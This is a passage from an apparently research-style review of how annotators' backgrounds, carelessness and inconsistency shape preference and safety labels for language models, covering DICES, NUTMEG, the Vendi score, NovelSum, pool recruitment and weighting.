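Other agreement measures would fit the formula, but their main results use alpha as the numerator and cross-replication reliability as the denominator. A group with in-group cohesion of 0.30 and cross-group cohesion of 0.20 has an index of 1.5. An index near 1 means group membership makes little difference to agreement, and an index below 1 means members agree more with outsiders than with each other.

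A small group can get an unusual index by chance. To test for this, Prabhakaran and colleagues keep each person's answers but randomly reassign the demographic profiles, so that each group becomes an arbitrary set of people. They recalculate the index, repeat this many times, and call the real value significant if fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are more extreme. Ordinary significance tests would be wrong here because they assume independent observations, whereas each person labels many items and each item receives many labels. Testing dozens of groups will also produce a few "significant" results by chance, so they report which results survive a correction for multiple tests.

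### What GRASP found in DICES

This kind of analysis needs far more labels per item than the usual three to five. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection made for this purpose. One part, DICES-350, contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable answer. In the United States, 123 recruited raters each judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 raters and 36,400 combinations of rater and conversation.

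The raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and similar problems. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. These ratings aren't preference data, because each one judges a single conversation, but they show how a diverse group of raters disagrees about safety, which developers often train for.

The final pool had 57 women and 47 men, and its five racial or ethnic groups were close enough in size that the effective number of groups was 4.9. Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant differences by age or by gender alone. Among the racial and ethnic groups, only Latine raters had a significant index. They found more differences when they combined race with gender.

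| Group | Raters | In-group cohesion | Cross-group cohesion | Group association index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| All Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.139 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

All six indices are significant at the 5% level, but only the index for White men, which is based on nine people, remains significant after correction for multiple tests. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute these men's cohesion to a strong tendency to choose "safe" over "unsafe", by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one in the whole pool. White raters as a whole had an unremarkable index of 0.908 because the category combined a cohesive group of men with a much less cohesive group of women, so a developer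 who checked race and gender separately would have missed the men's cohesion.

The results also depend on how cohesion is measured. Latine raters agreed with each other significantly more than other racial groups did when agreement was measured by alpha. White raters did when it was measured by entropy, even though their alpha was among the lowest. The two measures can differ because a group that mostly answers "safe" will have low entropy even if its members disagree about which few conversations are unsafe, whereas alpha corrects for the agreement expected by chance when most answers are the same.

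A high index doesn't necessarily mean that a group holds an unusual opinion, either. For the group with an index of 1.5, if the outsiders' agreement among themselves is 0.30, the normalised reliability is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67, which suggests a real difference of view. If the outsiders' agreement is only 0.15, the normalised reliability is 0.94, and the group holds nearly the same view as everyone else but applies it more consistently. The published DICES figures allow the same check for men and women. Their own alphas were 0.187 and 0.160, and the figure between them was 0.175, so the normalised value is about 1.01. On average, men and women rated these conversations the same way. Reporting the normalised figure beside the index would take little extra work.

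Which groups stand out depends on the task. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed D3, in which 4,309 raters from eight world regions judged how offensive social media comments were. Age did matter in this dataset, and raters over 50 from the Sinosphere, the region of Chinese cultural influence, had an index of 2.225, the highest in either dataset.

Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, applied the same framework to American political groups in two other datasets of online comments. Republican women had a high index in both (1.43 and 1.20), but women as a whole agreed with each other less than expected in one dataset and more than expected in the other. Which groups have distinctive views can therefore depend on the dataset, so developers would have to run a pilot on the kind of item they plan to label.

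### When disagreement is only carelessness

Annotators who hold a considered minority view lower alpha and raise entropy, but so do bored annotators who click at random. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates several causes of disagreement that call for different responses. If annotators ignored the instructions, developers can retrain or remove them. If the instructions were too vague to settle the answer, developers should rewrite them. If the annotators don't belong to the population the developers wanted, developers need to find other people, because more training won't help. If the answer depends on personal values, the dataset should record the disagreement.

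The pattern of disagreement can help to distinguish ambiguous texts from inattentive labelling. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined labels on political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Annotators often disagreed about whether a text was negative or neutral, at a stable rate in every batch, because indirect criticism in Setswana falls between the two. In the fifth to seventh batches, agreement fell further and confusion rose between all the labels, which is consistent with annotators not paying attention.

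Aroyo and colleagues looked for careless raters in DICES by their behaviour, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This avoids excluding raters for holding an unpopular opinion. Judging raters by their agreement with experts would have been much riskier, because the expert label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. In most of these, the expert rated the conversation unsafe and the crowd rated it safe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they still need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from noise.

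Many quality checks score annotators by how often they agree with the others, which can remove the people a diverse pool was meant to include. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes a statistical model that avoids this by giving each item a separate true label for each group. In this model, each annotation is either the true label for the annotator's group or "spam", and the model estimates how often each annotator spams. Someone who often disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group therefore counts as reliable.

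In a test on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels on each of 500 items, NUTMEG's estimates of the annotators' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth. The correlation was 0.58 for MACE, an older model that assumes one true label per item. NUTMEG recovered the minority's labels less accurately than the majority's, since some items had too few minority annotators to distinguish a real difference from spam. It also overestimated disagreement when disagreement was rare. The test favoured NUTMEG because everybody in a simulated group held the same view and the model was given each annotator's group. Views vary more within real groups, as they did among the White raters in DICES.

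Carelessness can distort the group association index too. Suppose that 30% of one group's labels are random clicks, that everyone else is careful, and that the two possible labels are equally common. Agreement between two members depends on both paying attention, so in-group cohesion falls to 49% (0.7 × 0.7) of its former value, while cross-group cohesion falls only to 70%. The index therefore drops by 30%. Prabhakaran and colleagues interpret a low index, such as the 0.540 for Asian women in DICES, as a sign of subgroups that agree more with outsiders. But that group had only nine people, so one or two inattentive raters missed by the screening might also explain its low index.

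Some annotators pay attention and still have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that methods for serving people with different values don't apply in such cases. Someone who sees no difference between two legal summaries still has to choose one, and a hundred such people will produce a split that looks like deep disagreement. Showing annotators a few of the same pairs again later would help distinguish the two, because someone with a real minority view will tend to repeat their choice, while someone choosing at random will repeat it only half the time.

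### How much ground the texts cover

To compare texts by meaning, researchers usually use a language model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. The simplest measure of coverage is the mean distance between all pairs of embeddings. It is also the most widely used, according to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026).

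A weakness of the mean pairwise distance is that it barely rises when topics are added to an already varied set. Suppose a large set of prompts is divided equally among unrelated topics, with a distance of 0 between prompts on the same topic and 1 between prompts on different topics. The mean is 0.5 for two topics, 0.75 for four and 0.99 for a hundred. Going from a hundred topics to a thousand adds less than 0.01.

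The Vendi score avoids this by extending the ecologists' effective number to things that are only partly alike. Developers first choose a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical texts and 0 for unrelated ones, and write the similarity of every pair into a table, or matrix, K. For two identical prompts and one unrelated prompt it is

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The next step is to divide K by the number of texts and find its eigenvalues, which here are the shares of the set taken up by each separate kind of prompt. They are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The score is then the exponential of their entropy:

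$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{1}{3}\right)=\exp(0.637)\approx 1.89$$

The three prompts score 1.89, meaning they are as varied as 1.89 unrelated prompts. Three unrelated prompts would score 3, and three copies of one prompt would score 1. The score is a little below 2 because one of the two distinct prompts appears twice, and deleting the duplicate would raise it to exactly 2. A set with 90 copies of one prompt and 10 of the other would score only 1.38. In the example with equally common topics, a hundred topics score 100 and a thousand score 1,000.

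The same formula works for the candidate responses to a single prompt. If two responses have a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 and the score is about 1.75. Calculating the score from the whole table is slow for large datasets because the time grows with the cube of the number of texts. Friedman and Dieng show that, with embeddings, developers can get the same result from a much smaller matrix.

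Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures, including these two, on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences whose make-up they controlled. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread among them, and how far apart the topics were, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets in the right order. No measure was best at everything. The Vendi score had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the right order and clearly beat mean distance, which Su and colleagues advise against using. Graph entropy, which links the texts into a network and measures the network's structure, was best overall, at 0.88.

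### Does measured diversity predict a better model?

A measure can rank such test sets correctly and still have little to do with how well a model learns. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each, trained the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model separately on each, and compared the resulting models on two benchmarks with GPT-4 as the judge. They then checked which diversity measures correlated with the models' scores.

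Their own measure, NovelSum, adds up how new each text is compared with the others in the dataset. The novelty of text *i* is

$$v(x_i)=\sum_{j\neq i} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_i(j)}\;\sigma(x_j)^{0.5}\;d(x_i,x_j)$$

Here d is the distance between two embeddings, and rank_i(j) is 1 for the nearest neighbour of text *i*, 2 for the next nearest, and so on. Close neighbours therefore get the most weight, and near-copies of a text lower its novelty because their distance from it is almost zero. In a dataset of 10,000 texts, a single near-copy accounts for only about a tenth of the total rank weight, but a hundred account for about half. The factor σ is larger where the original data source is crowded. Yang and colleagues include it because a model can learn different things from two mathematics problems with similar embeddings.

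| Measure | Correlation with Llama scores (53 datasets) | Correlation with Qwen scores (25 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Entropy across clusters of texts | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Cluster inertia (spread around cluster centres) | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Sum of cosine distances | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Proportion of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |

For datasets of equal size, the sum of distances gives the same ranking as the mean. The Vendi score did barely better than the mean distance on Llama, but it clearly led in Su and colleagues' test, which did not include NovelSum.

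The correlation of 0.97 probably overstates how well NovelSum predicts performance. Some of the 53 datasets contained only 100 distinct examples, repeated to make 10,000, and almost any model trained on those would do badly. Others came from different sources, whose examples may have differed in quality as well as variety. The correlation also depends on the settings, and raising the exponent on σ from 0.5 to 1 cut it to 0.76 on Llama. Using NovelSum to choose the training data gave more convincing evidence. Models trained on 10,000 examples picked for high novelty had an average combined score of 1.55, compared with 1.20 for random picks and 1.32 for the best rival method.

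These results come from instruction-tuning data, which gives a model one example answer to each prompt, rather than preference data, which compares alternative answers. NovelSum could measure how varied the prompts in a preference dataset are, but these results don't show that a higher value would produce a better reward model. NovelSum also wouldn't measure whether the two responses in each pair differ in anything people care about, such as the values they express.

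### What embeddings miss and what gibberish gains

Every measure based on embeddings depends on the model that produced the embeddings. When Su and colleagues switched models, mean distance went from weak to strong at detecting how evenly the topics were spread. When they used a model trained to recognise writing style, the measures could no longer detect differences in meaning. In feedback data, a religious and a secular reply to a grieving user may therefore have similar embeddings because both are gentle messages about loss, while the same advice worded formally and casually may have very different ones. Checking a few dozen such pairs by hand before trusting a score would take little time.

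*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) fixed its set of diversity measures in advance, some for meaning, some for style and some for wording. There are many embedding models to choose from, so researchers could otherwise keep trying them until one gave the answer they wanted.

Diversity measures can also give nonsense a high score. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compared sets of four sentences that all had to use the words "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple". The sentences in one set described different situations, including a couple who left the dog at home, while those in the other rearranged the same statement. A measure based on overlapping runs of words, or n-grams, rated the rearranged set as more diverse, while a Vendi score based on embeddings correctly rated it as less diverse.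 Measures of word overlap also gave high scores to sentences whose words had been shuffled at random. Embeddings were more reliable, but a gibberish prompt could still raise the score if its embedding were far from those of all the sensible prompts.

For this reason, Friedman and Dieng say that the Vendi score needs to be paired with a measure of quality. The problem gets worse if developers train a model to maximise diversity, since the model can then earn reward with irrelevant or malformed text. To address this, *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards a response for being different only if its quality passes a threshold, which depends on how well the original model answered the same prompt.

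Filtering for quality may remove useful variety along with poor data. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing web pages for a model's initial training. Its method raised the Vendi score by 21% over random selection, but a popular quality filter produced a model with higher average accuracy on seven language tests, 50.2% against 48.9%. However, the model trained on the filtered pages was worse at predicting computer code, apparently because the filter had removed too many pages containing code.

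## How annotators' backgrounds change the labels and the trained model

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, examined whether groups judge the same texts differently and whether any differences carry over to models trained on their judgements. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online research platform, to rate a language model's responses, then trained other models on the ratings from different groups.

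Each participant rated five responses, drawn at random from a pool of 1,761, for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". All the prompts related to gender, and some were hostile, such as a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". Ali and colleagues generated the responses with an "uncensored" model that lacks safety filtering, sometimes telling it to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. On average three people rated each response, and their scores differed in about 85% of cases.

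### From group ratings to group-trained models

Ali and colleagues report that men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants. (The abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives, which is the figure for sensitivity.) The regression tables in Ali and colleagues' extended version (2025) show that these percentages are differences in odds, so the differences are smaller than they sound. If half of White participants call a response emotionally aware, the odds are 1 to 1. For Black participants the odds would be 1.44 to 1, so 59% would call it emotionally aware.

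Of the 70 comparisons between groups in the tables, seven were significant. Chance alone would produce three or four, but several of the seven were too strong to attribute to chance. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

Ali and colleagues trained seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' responses from 0 to 1.

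| Groups compared | Quality | Odds of a higher rating (first group relative to second) | Score of first group's models minus second's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 0.82 | +0.035 |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | −0.049 |
| Black and White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | −0.046 |

The differences between the models look much smaller than 18% or 44%, in large part because the units differ. An odds ratio of 0.82 lowers a 50% share to 45%, and that 5-point drop is not far from the 3.5 points between the models. Comparing the differences with the overall effect of training is more informative. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, so the choice between men's and women's ratings mattered about a seventh as much. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised that score by only 0.083, and the differences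 between groups are more than half that size.

Models trained on feedback from the groups that saw more emotional awareness in the responses scored lower on it. Perhaps stricter raters give a model a clearer signal. Or perhaps GPT-4o-mini, which scored the models, rates emotional awareness more as liberal and White participants do, in which case the models trained on conservative or Black feedback may have learned something that its scores don't capture. Ali and colleagues compared its scores with those of two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but this can't show which explanation is right. The study's premise is that people see these qualities differently, so relying on one judge for the final measurement is odd. Asking conservatives and liberals to rate the responses of both models would have been a more direct test.

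The seven models all learned from the same sets of ratings, so their consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, and another sample of men and women might give a different result. Each person also saw only five responses from the shared pool. With 138 Black participants and about three raters per response, only about a third of the responses would have had a Black rater, so the two groups' training data differed in which responses were rated as well as who rated them. Training models on ratings from two random halves of one group would show how large a difference can arise without a difference in background.

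The choice of prompts also limits the results. Men and women probably disagree more about hostile remarks about women than about a recipe or a piece of code, so 0.035 may be a high estimate of how much an annotator's gender usually matters.

### Does keeping disagreement make a model safer?

Ali and colleagues next trained models on everyone's toxicity ratings, combined in five different ways. They conclude that preserving disagreement works best, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. But they did not equalise the amount of data across the five methods, although they had done so for the groups.

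| Training data | Labels available | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rating at random for each response | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Only responses with full consensus | About 260 | 0.039 |

The figure of 260 is an estimate from the 85% rate of disagreement. Full consensus therefore had about a twentieth as much data as the full set, and majority vote had about a third as much. Because full consensus had so little data, its poor result is weak evidence about whether agreement makes good training data.

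Averaging is the most informative comparison. It leaves one label per response and no record of who disagreed, yet it achieved 95% of the reduction that came from keeping every rating, so the benefit can't come mainly from preserving minority views. Averaging does use all three ratings, whereas majority vote often uses just one. If three people answer "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", no answer has a majority, and Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random. This would explain why majority vote did hardly better than picking one rating. Their results are a good argument for using every rating, but they don't show that a model gains from learning that people disagree.

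The comparison of rating scales has a similar problem. The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, a three-point scale by 0.225 and a two-point scale by 0.198, but nobody gave ratings on the shorter scales. Ali and colleagues created them by merging categories in the original ratings, and dropped the neutral ratings for the two-point version. Merging creates ties, which leave DPO without a preferred response to learn from. The experiment measures what developers lose by simplifying ratings after collecting them, and people asked a yes-or-no question might have answered differently.

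Ali and colleagues compared DPO with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and training favours those with above-average rewards. They trained for low toxicity and high emotional awareness together. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with 0.020 and 0.029 for GRPO. It would be rash to generalise from this result, because the GRPO rewards were human ratings converted to numbers, and it is unclear how rewards were assigned to the model's new responses, which nobody had rated.

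Training with DPO for two aims at once also reduced toxicity by about a third less than training for low toxicity alone. This may be because participants rated as toxic about 21% of the responses they found emotionally aware, so some training pairs for one aim would have worked against the other.

### How little a profile predicts

Members of the same group disagreed a great deal in this study. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants, 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black participants. An alpha of 0.38 means that two women rating the same response disagreed 62% as much as would be expected by chance.

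In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured the role of background more directly. They asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and recorded ten demographic traits and 21 psychological measures for each person, including moral values and empathy. These traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the statistical model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%.

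Li and colleagues point out that traits could never have explained much of the total variation, since most of it comes from differences between prompts. Even the 6.9% may be too high. That model used 24 predictors built from the traits of only 100 people, so some of the fit could be due to chance. The analysis also accounted for the repeated use of each prompt but not for each person giving 150 ratings, which makes the effects of traits look more certain than they are.

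A trained model might find patterns that these statistics miss. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to predict how a particular person would rate a text. They combined five datasets with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 annotators in the United States, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received either the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary ID number, or both.

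When the model predicted how annotators seen in training would label new texts, the demographic profile improved predictions a little. The annotator's ID number improved them much more, and adding the profile to the ID brought no substantial further gain. For annotators not seen in training, the profile barely helped.

Orlikowski and colleagues then traced the profile's apparent benefit mostly to annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the data. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, her profile identifies her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women. Profiles that many people shared brought no consistent gain. Earlier work cited in their paper had found profiles more useful than IDs, so the result may depend on the dataset and the model. Still, it is a strong argument for disaggregated data, because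 a person's past judgements predict their next one far better than their demographic group does.

The composition of the annotator pool can matter even when group membership barely predicts individual answers. For the response that 50% of one group and 59% of another would call emotionally aware, group membership explains less than 1% of the variation in answers in a pool with equal numbers of each. But a pool drawn only from the second group would give an average nine percentage points higher than one drawn only from the first, which is enough to change the majority label when opinion is close to even. This effect applies to averages over many annotators, and it gives no reason to expect that two or three people from a group will represent its views.

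### Values, experience and expertise

Demographic categories may be weak predictors because they only stand in for what people believe or have experienced. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) reviews earlier findings that political ideology and attitudes to language, as well as gender and race, shape judgements of toxicity. It looks for better predictors in what people disclose about their hobbies, jobs, attitudes and relationships. Jiang and colleagues (2024), cited by Orlikowski and colleagues, found that attitudes directly related to the task mattered more than demographics when people labelled sexist texts.

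In *Whose Values?* (2025), participants marked which of 19 basic values, such as achievement or personal security, a social media post expressed. For eight of the values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post.

Experience also mattered in PluriHarms, where people who had encountered more toxicity online rated prompts as more harmful. This was among the strongest effects of any trait, whereas race, income, religion and sexual orientation had no significant effect by themselves. A developer building a safety dataset might therefore learn more from asking annotators about online abuse than about income. But the gain would be modest, since the 6.9% in that study already includes values, empathy and experience as well as demographics.

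There is less evidence on expertise. In DICES, expert labels differ from the crowd's majority labels, so replacing a crowd with experts changes the data. Li and colleagues recorded education and familiarity with AI but not professional knowledge, so their results can't show whether a nurse and a lawyer would judge a medical question differently after accounting for their other traits.

### Is there always a preference to record?

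All of this assumes that labels express what annotators think. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that labels often don't. They draw on survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. A constructed preference has a little more substance, because the person forms it on the spot from whatever feature of the question stands out.

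Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for people who had unknowingly rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as signs of confusion or inattention, and one as a real but unsettled view.

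These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, since the 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent and the researchers classified them based on their own reading. Their wider count of inconsistency in PRISM is less reliable because, in more than half of the 136 pairs of scores it includes, the two responses were different and may have deserved different scores.

Their most striking result comes from PluriHarms, where they report that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Here nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to define inconsistency another way:

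$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within one theme}}{\text{variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings}}$$

A theme is a type of harm, such as self-harm or threats to privacy. PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and severe prompts, so an annotator who rates a question about recognising the signs of self-harm at 20 and a request for instructions at 90 will look inconsistent, while one who rates both at 95 will look consistent. The measure may therefore classify careful readers as inconsistent. This could also explain why the "consistent" half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret that gap as a sign that unstable annotators are more permissive.

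The 18.6% figure is doubtful. Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half, then simulated five-person majority votes. According to their appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%) flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. Only the two counts combined give roughly 18.6%. Dropping half the annotators at random would also have flipped some verdicts, because the dataset concentrates on borderline prompts. A developer who used this filter would probably get a stricter model, but not necessarily one that reflects people's views more faithfully. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that such filtering improves a reward model.

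### The case for treating disagreement as information

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, worry that developers discard too much disagreement between annotators. They use "human label variation" for differences that come from people's perspectives or from real ambiguity, rather than from mistakes such as a misclick or a misread instruction. Researchers first treated this variation as noise and later as a signal that could improve a model's performance. Xu and colleagues want them to treat it as a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself, which means a preference dataset should record the range of human judgements even if a model trained on it scores no better.

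Some researchers argue for preserving annotators' disagreement, citing mainly *Diverging Preferences*, which found disagreement in over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets and attributed less than a quarter of it to pure error. They add that preserving disagreement need not prevent a decision, since a divided court still issues one binding ruling and publishes the dissenting opinions beside it.

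Ghafouri and colleagues' findings contradict this less directly than they may seem to. *Diverging Preferences* asked whether two people had good reason to disagree, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues asked whether the same person would give the same answer again. Both findings can hold for a single prompt. When asked whether Kanye West is a good role model, a neutral reply may strike one reader as balanced and another as evasive, and one annotator in PRISM, who scored such a reply 87 and then 54, may have had both reactions on different days. But the argument for preserving disagreement for its own sake applies only when the ratings reflect people's views, so it doesn't apply to the three ratings of "Hi there!".

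Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted which annotators were inconsistent, so developers cannot avoid inconsistency by recruiting different people.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeated questions can separate stable disagreement from unstable answers. Suppose each annotator has some probability *p* of choosing response A over response B, and *p* varies from person to person. If people answer independently each time, then

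$$\text{repeat rate}-\text{agreement between different people}=2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where the repeat rate is how often a person makes the same choice again. Imagine that annotators split evenly on a prompt, so two different people agree half the time. If half of them choose A 90% of the time and the rest choose it 10% of the time, each person will repeat their choice 82% of the time, and the gap of 32 points reveals two firm camps. If everyone is choosing at random, the repeat rate is also 50% and the gap vanishes. A repeat rate of 58% would fit people who lean only 70–30 one way or the other. With one label per person, all three situations look the same.

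Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't remember their answer. In their example, repeating 5% of a job with 10,000 labels at $0.50 each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Those 500 repeats would be enough to estimate how often annotators give the same answer twice, to within about four percentage points. Repeats are less useful for judging individuals. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 per annotator, but someone who chooses at random will give the same answer on 14 or more of 20 repeats about 6% of the time.

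It also helps to swap the positions of the two responses the second time. Otherwise, an annotator who always chooses the response on the left will appear to have consistent preferences.

Having annotators label the same items again can't reveal that they understand the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may repeat their choices perfectly, and they will look like two groups with opposing values. Asking a few annotators to explain their choices would reveal the difference, and the developers could then write clearer instructions instead of training a separate reward model for each group.

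## Recruiting and weighting an annotator pool

Before recruiting annotators, developers have to decide whom they should represent. A product's users, the adults of a country and the people affected by a model's answers are different populations, and a pool that matches one may misrepresent the others. Screening can also narrow the population. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) wanted US adults to propose principles for a chatbot. A pilot open to people who had never come across generative AI produced poor data, so they admitted only people who had read about the technology or discussed it with family and friends. They assumed this wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But by that figure, the filter could have excluded about two in five adults.

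Researchers next choose which characteristics to balance. The best ones affect people's answers and have a known distribution in the target population. Censuses record age and gender but not experience of online abuse, which predicted ratings in PluriHarms better than most traits did. Recruitment companies' tools can also limit the choice. Huang and colleagues balanced age, gender, income and geography, but could not balance race because they depended on the demographic tools of a survey company, PureSpectrum.

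Combinations of characteristics are harder to balance than single ones. Four age bands, two genders, five ethnic groups and three levels of education make 120 combinations, so a pool of 300 people averages 2.5 people in each. Developers usually match each characteristic separately, which can give a pool the right shares of women and Black people but hardly any Black women.

In a random sample, everyone in the target population has a known chance of selection. This requires something like a complete list of the population, and many of the people selected will decline. Quota sampling is cheaper. Developers decide how many people they want in each category and accept volunteers until every category is full. The pool then matches the population on the chosen characteristics, but the volunteers may still be unusual in other ways. For example, a 70-year-old who answers online surveys for money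 is probably more comfortable with computers than most people of that age.

### Where developers find annotators

Crowdwork platforms such as MTurk and Prolific let developers recruit individuals directly, and some can apply quotas. Labelling vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI manage the workers for the developer, which suits long projects with detailed instructions, but the developer may learn little about who the workers are. Survey panels hold demographic details about their members and suit quotas well, though members may be more used to short questions than to comparing long answers. Experts bring knowledge that the other routes can't guarantee, but they are scarce, expensive and mostly highly educated.

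In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the published documentation of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba for details about annotators. OpenAI gave one of the fullest accounts in 2022, when it described the 40 contractors it had hired through Upwork and Scale AI to label data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About half were Southeast Asian and 17% were American, three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had a degree. Anthropic published similar details for HH-RLHF. Meta described how it tested annotators for Llama 2, but not how many it hired or where they lived. Google wrote that it considered gender, age, race and ethnicity for certain projects, but did not make clear whether these included preference data. Alibaba disclosed nothing about its annotators.

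AI companies then disclosed less about their annotators. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic wrote only that several "data work platforms" engage and manage its workers. Chalkidis found no information about annotators' demographics in the documentation of the newest models, up to GPT-5 in August 2025, so outsiders can't check whose preferences these models learned. Chalkidis also notes that journalists have reported large-scale outsourcing to the Global South that the companies don't acknowledge in their documents. Commercial secrecy and the growing use of AI feedback may each explain part of the decline in disclosure.

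OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers about which content was sensitive and how to rank responses. Selecting for agreement finds people who understand the task, but on contested questions it also favours people who share the researchers' opinions. Bai and colleagues did not filter workers by agreement, partly because they hoped to get more diverse data. A reasonable compromise is to test agreement only on items with a clear answer, such as a response that relies on an invented statistic.

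Developers should also give each annotator an identifier from the start and record the characteristics they plan to balance, because nobody can later reweight an anonymous dataset such as HH-RLHF by age or region.

### Correcting the balance with weights

Recruitment rarely meets its targets exactly. Weighting corrects the remaining imbalance by counting some people's answers more than others'. Each person's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the pool.

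In the earlier pooling example, two groups choose response A over response B with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The first group makes up 60% of the target population but might supply only 30 of the 100 people in a pool.

| Group | People in the pool | Share of target population | Weight | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 60% | 0.60/0.30 = 2 | 0.9 |
| Second | 70 | 40% | 0.40/0.70 = 0.571 | 0.2 |

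Without weights, A wins 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% of comparisons, so a reward model fitted to these choices would score B higher by 0.36. With weights, A wins 62% of comparisons, as it would in a pool that matches the population, and scores 0.49 higher than B. To apply the weights in training, developers multiply the penalty for each recorded choice by the weight of the person who made it. If people contributed different numbers of labels, developers also have to divide each person's weight among their labels. Otherwise, annotators who labeled more will count for more than others in their group.

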